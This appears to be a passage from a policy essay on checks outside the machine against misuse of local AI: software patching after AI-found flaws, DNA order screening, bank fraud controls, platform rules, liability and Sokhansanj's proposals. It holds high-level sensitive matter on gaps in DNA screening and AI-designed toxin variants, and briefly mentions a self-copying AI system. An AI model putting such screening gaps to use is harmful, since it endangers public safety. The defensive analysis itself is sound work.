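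Firefox is a favourable case for defenders because it has a large security team and updates itself. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber still found 81 more previously unknown flaws in it and suggested fixes to Mozilla. So defenders with access to the best closed models get a new head start with each generation. But they have to fix nearly every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one or two.

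Most software has far fewer people maintaining it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found. In a critical review covered by Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4%. The true share may be higher, since a maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. The blogger jyn argues in *a year to fix security* that frontier models can find and fix flaws in the time left, but that deploying the fixes is the hard part.

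### The PHP emergency

Fixing a known flaw can be slow, as it was in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. An outside audit in 2024 found one of the two flaws that later became known as PHP2Shell. Nobody then knew how to attack a server with it, and every possible repair risked breaking other software. The work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation explained that its small security team made decisions by consensus and feared choosing the wrong repair (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

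*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts how a security company called Calif used AI to help develop working attacks from old flaws in PHP in 2026. The flaws let an outsider run commands on a server without an account. A review by AI companies alarmed the PHP developers in August, and they planned to publish the repairs on October 21. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the flaws leaked a day early. Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack four days before the repairs came out.

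On October 21, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP and how to tell if the fix had arrived. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale attacks began soon after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

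Whittaker concluded nine days later that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The mild outcome doesn't show whether it had, because nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded if the websites had stayed online.

About two months passed between the alarm in August and the repair, well within the usual lag. The process was slow before the alarm and after the repair, because the developers had left a known flaw open for two years and a great many separate operators then had to install the fix. The PHP Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and now wants the companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). Repairs reach internet routers and phones even more slowly, often after weeks or months.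 Cornelißen reports that Epoch AI's researchers worry most about these devices.

### Checks on DNA orders

Someone who wants to use a local model to harm others usually also needs something they must get from someone else. Suppliers can refuse to provide it without knowing whether the customer used AI, so their checks work equally well whether the customer got help from a model on a laptop, a model in a data centre or a textbook.

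The most discussed check against biological weapons is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Scientists send a sequence to a specialised company, which makes the DNA. The company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins and check that the customer works for a real laboratory. An industry group whose members do both voluntarily has long estimated that they make up about 80% of the market.

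The law on DNA screening was still weak at the end of 2025. In 2024 the Biden administration wrote rules requiring federally funded researchers to buy DNA from companies that screen their orders. President Trump told officials in May 2025 to revise or replace the rules within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. His administration's AI plan of July 2025 again called for such a requirement for federally funded institutions. No American law required every DNA company to screen, and Britain had only voluntary guidance. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states still had to approve.

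Voluntary screening has failed in tests. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 companies had sent them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, in an experiment the FBI had approved. Companies also generally can't see what a customer has ordered elsewhere, and some laboratories have machines to make their own DNA. AI can also design proteins that may work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. A team led by Microsoft showed in 2025 that screening programs missed many such designs. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

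Screening can't stop someone who takes a pathogen from nature or steals it from a laboratory. Toner therefore lists screening alongside measures that would help against any outbreak, such as better disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment and vaccines that work against many viruses.

### Banks and platforms

A fraudster with a perfect email still has to receive the victim's money, and banks can sometimes prevent that. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the name on a transfer matches the account before the customer confirms it. Banks can also freeze money after the victim reports the crime. In 2023, the FBI's recovery team took on cases worth $758 million and got banks to hold $538 million (71%), according to the bureau's internet crime report for that year.

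Banks and email companies can use AI to protect their customers. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes models that learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, such as card fraud or phishing emails. A bank has an advantage over a fraudster with a laptop because it sees payments from millions of customers.

Platforms can limit how far harmful material spreads. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires them to remove intimate images published without the person's consent, including ones made with AI, within 48 hours of a valid request. Removal comes too late to prevent the first humiliation, and the requirement doesn't cover pictures that classmates send to each other privately. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that platforms ask for proof that a new account belongs to a human, which would make bot campaigns more expensive but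 would also make life harder for people who need to stay anonymous.

Laws that give platforms new duties don't always have much effect. The EU's 2019 copyright directive was supposed to make large sites filter uploads, but Moody writes that most governments haven't tried to specify how the filters should work.

### Police and liability

Fraud, hacking and blackmail are crimes whatever tool the offender uses, so governments don't need a new law against committing each one with AI. Punishment deters people who expect to be caught, but it does little to deter offenders in countries that don't prosecute them, or terrorists who are willing to die.

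Civil liability can shift the cost of a harm to someone who can prevent it. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to repay up to £85,000 to most consumers tricked into sending money to a fraudster. The sender's firm and the recipient's firm each pay half, so both have a reason to look for suspicious accounts. The rule doesn't protect larger companies, which the most expensive email frauds target.

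It is harder to hold anyone liable for a local model, and the victim often can't find the person who ran it. Sokhansanj notes that courts haven't settled how far users, app makers and model developers share responsibility, and that the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. The EU's revised product liability law covers software but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

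### Sokhansanj's proposals for local AI

Sokhansanj is one of the few writers to propose rules specifically for AI on private machines. In a 2025 review, Sokhansanj makes six proposals, three technical and three about policy, and rejects mandatory controls because they would destroy the privacy that makes local AI valuable. The table shows how much each proposal depends on cooperation.

| Proposal | Who has to cooperate | Likely effect on a deliberate offender |
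|---|---|---|
| Voluntary labels that show where content came from | People who create and share content | Small, though a fake may stand out if most honest content has a label |
| "Ethical runtime environments", optional safety software around a model | The user | None, because the user can switch it off |
| Monitoring of public open-source projects | Developers who work in the open | Early warning of some harmful models |
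| Many overlapping governing bodies | Regulators, model-hosting sites and professional groups | Indirect |
| Community participation in setting rules | Developers, users and people affected by AI | Indirect |
| Legal "safe harbours" for careful developers and users | Anyone who wants the protection | None for someone who hides |

The optional safety software would help people who mean no harm. A parent could restrict what a model says to a child, and a therapist could block answers that might hurt a vulnerable patient. The software could also warn the user if someone had tampered with the model before the download.

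A safe harbour would protect developers and users from being sued over harm they couldn't reasonably have foreseen, if they had taken certain precautions. Ohio has a similar law for companies that suffer a data breach despite reasonable security. Sokhansanj hopes a safe harbour would keep developers from hiding their work for fear of lawsuits, but acknowledges the criticism that such laws can simply give powerful companies immunity.

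Of the six proposals, only monitoring open-source projects could reveal a danger to outsiders without the offender's help. It would still miss a model that someone modifies at home and never publishes. Sokhansanj calls the proposals a starting point and admits that researchers have little evidence about how people use or misuse local AI. The proposals could improve how well-meaning people use it, which may prevent many accidents, but they are a poor defence against crime.

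### Which harms these defences suit

Defences outside the machine are best suited to stopping fraud, because the offender has to go through a bank, the bank can learn from every attempt, and a victim can sometimes get the money back. They are also suited to stopping political bot campaigns, because platforms can delete the accounts. Fast updates protect people from attacks on well-maintained software and leave a self-copying AI system with fewer machines to break into.

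These protections work much less well for a small hospital or town council with old equipment and nobody to update it. Such places need money and staff more than warnings, because a six-month head start doesn't help an organisation that takes two years to replace a server.

Outside checks work worst against sexual abuse imagery. An offender can make it without buying anything or contacting anyone, so no one else has a chance to intervene before the harm. The same is true of a stalker who uses a local model to sift through a victim's posts.

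Biological weapons fall in between. An attacker needs materials and laboratory skill, so there are several chances to stop the plan, and a company that sells synthetic DNA may notice a suspicious order that no AI provider could see. But although stopping 97% of frauds would nearly solve a bank's problem, a single missed DNA order could start a pandemic. For the few harms of that size, checks outside the machine can't replace keeping the most dangerous knowledge out of published models.
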